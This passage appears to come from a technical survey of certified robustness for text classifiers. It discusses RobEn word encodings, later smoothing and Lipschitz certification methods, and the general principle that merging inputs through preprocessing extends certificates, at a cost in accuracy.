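| RobEn, balanced clusters | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

A spelling corrector also maps many spellings to one word. But a learned corrector sometimes picks the wrong word, and finding every such mistake would require trying every spelling variant.

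RobEn did better, with a certified accuracy of 81.4%, against an attacker who may only reorder the inner letters of each word. These reorderings form a group. Two words need to share a code only if they are reorderings of each other, like "trail" and "trial", so there are no chains and the encoding loses much less information.

Later methods mostly avoid merging words. *CERT-ED* (2024) smooths by randomly deleting parts of the text, and certifies predictions against inserted, deleted and replaced words. *CluCERT* (2025) applies smoothing to language models by randomly replacing words with others of similar meaning. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) extends Lipschitz certificates to text by bounding how much a single inserted, deleted or replaced character can change the margin between two classes. If the margin is 2.5 and each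 edit changes it by at most 1, two edits cannot change the label. On a set of news articles, the method certified only 38.8% of the labels against one edit and 13.9% against two. RobEn allows an error in every word, but only errors that keep the first and last letters.

### Merging inputs in general

RobEn and the orbit argument are both cases of a more general rule. Let c be any preprocessing step and h the classifier that reads its output, so f(x) = h(c(x)). Suppose f is constant on a certified region B around x. If c gives x′ the same output as some z in B, then

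f(x′) = h(c(x′)) = h(c(z)) = f(z) = f(x).

The certificate therefore extends to every input that c merges with a member of B. The step c needn't come from a group, be continuous or have any other particular structure. Canonical poses merge all rotated copies of a point cloud, and Set-LLM effectively merges all orders of the answer options. Converting text to lower case likewise extends a certificate to every capitalization of the certified text.

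Merging works well with monotonicity when some edits are reversible and others are not. Attackers can load a library either when the program starts or while it runs, and can easily switch between the two. Incer and colleagues therefore merged the two features into one. Attackers can also add libraries but can't easily remove those the malware needs, so the detector is monotone in the merged feature.

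Merging discards information. If 100 test sentences share one code and 70 of them are positive, any classifier that receives only the code gets at least 30 wrong. How much this matters depends on the task. For example, Jones and colleagues note that merging the numbers 2 and 6 is harmless for telling odd numbers from even ones, but not for finding the remainder after division by 3. The same balanced clusters lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy by 3.9 points at recognizing paraphrases, but by 15.5 points at judging whether one sentence follows from another.
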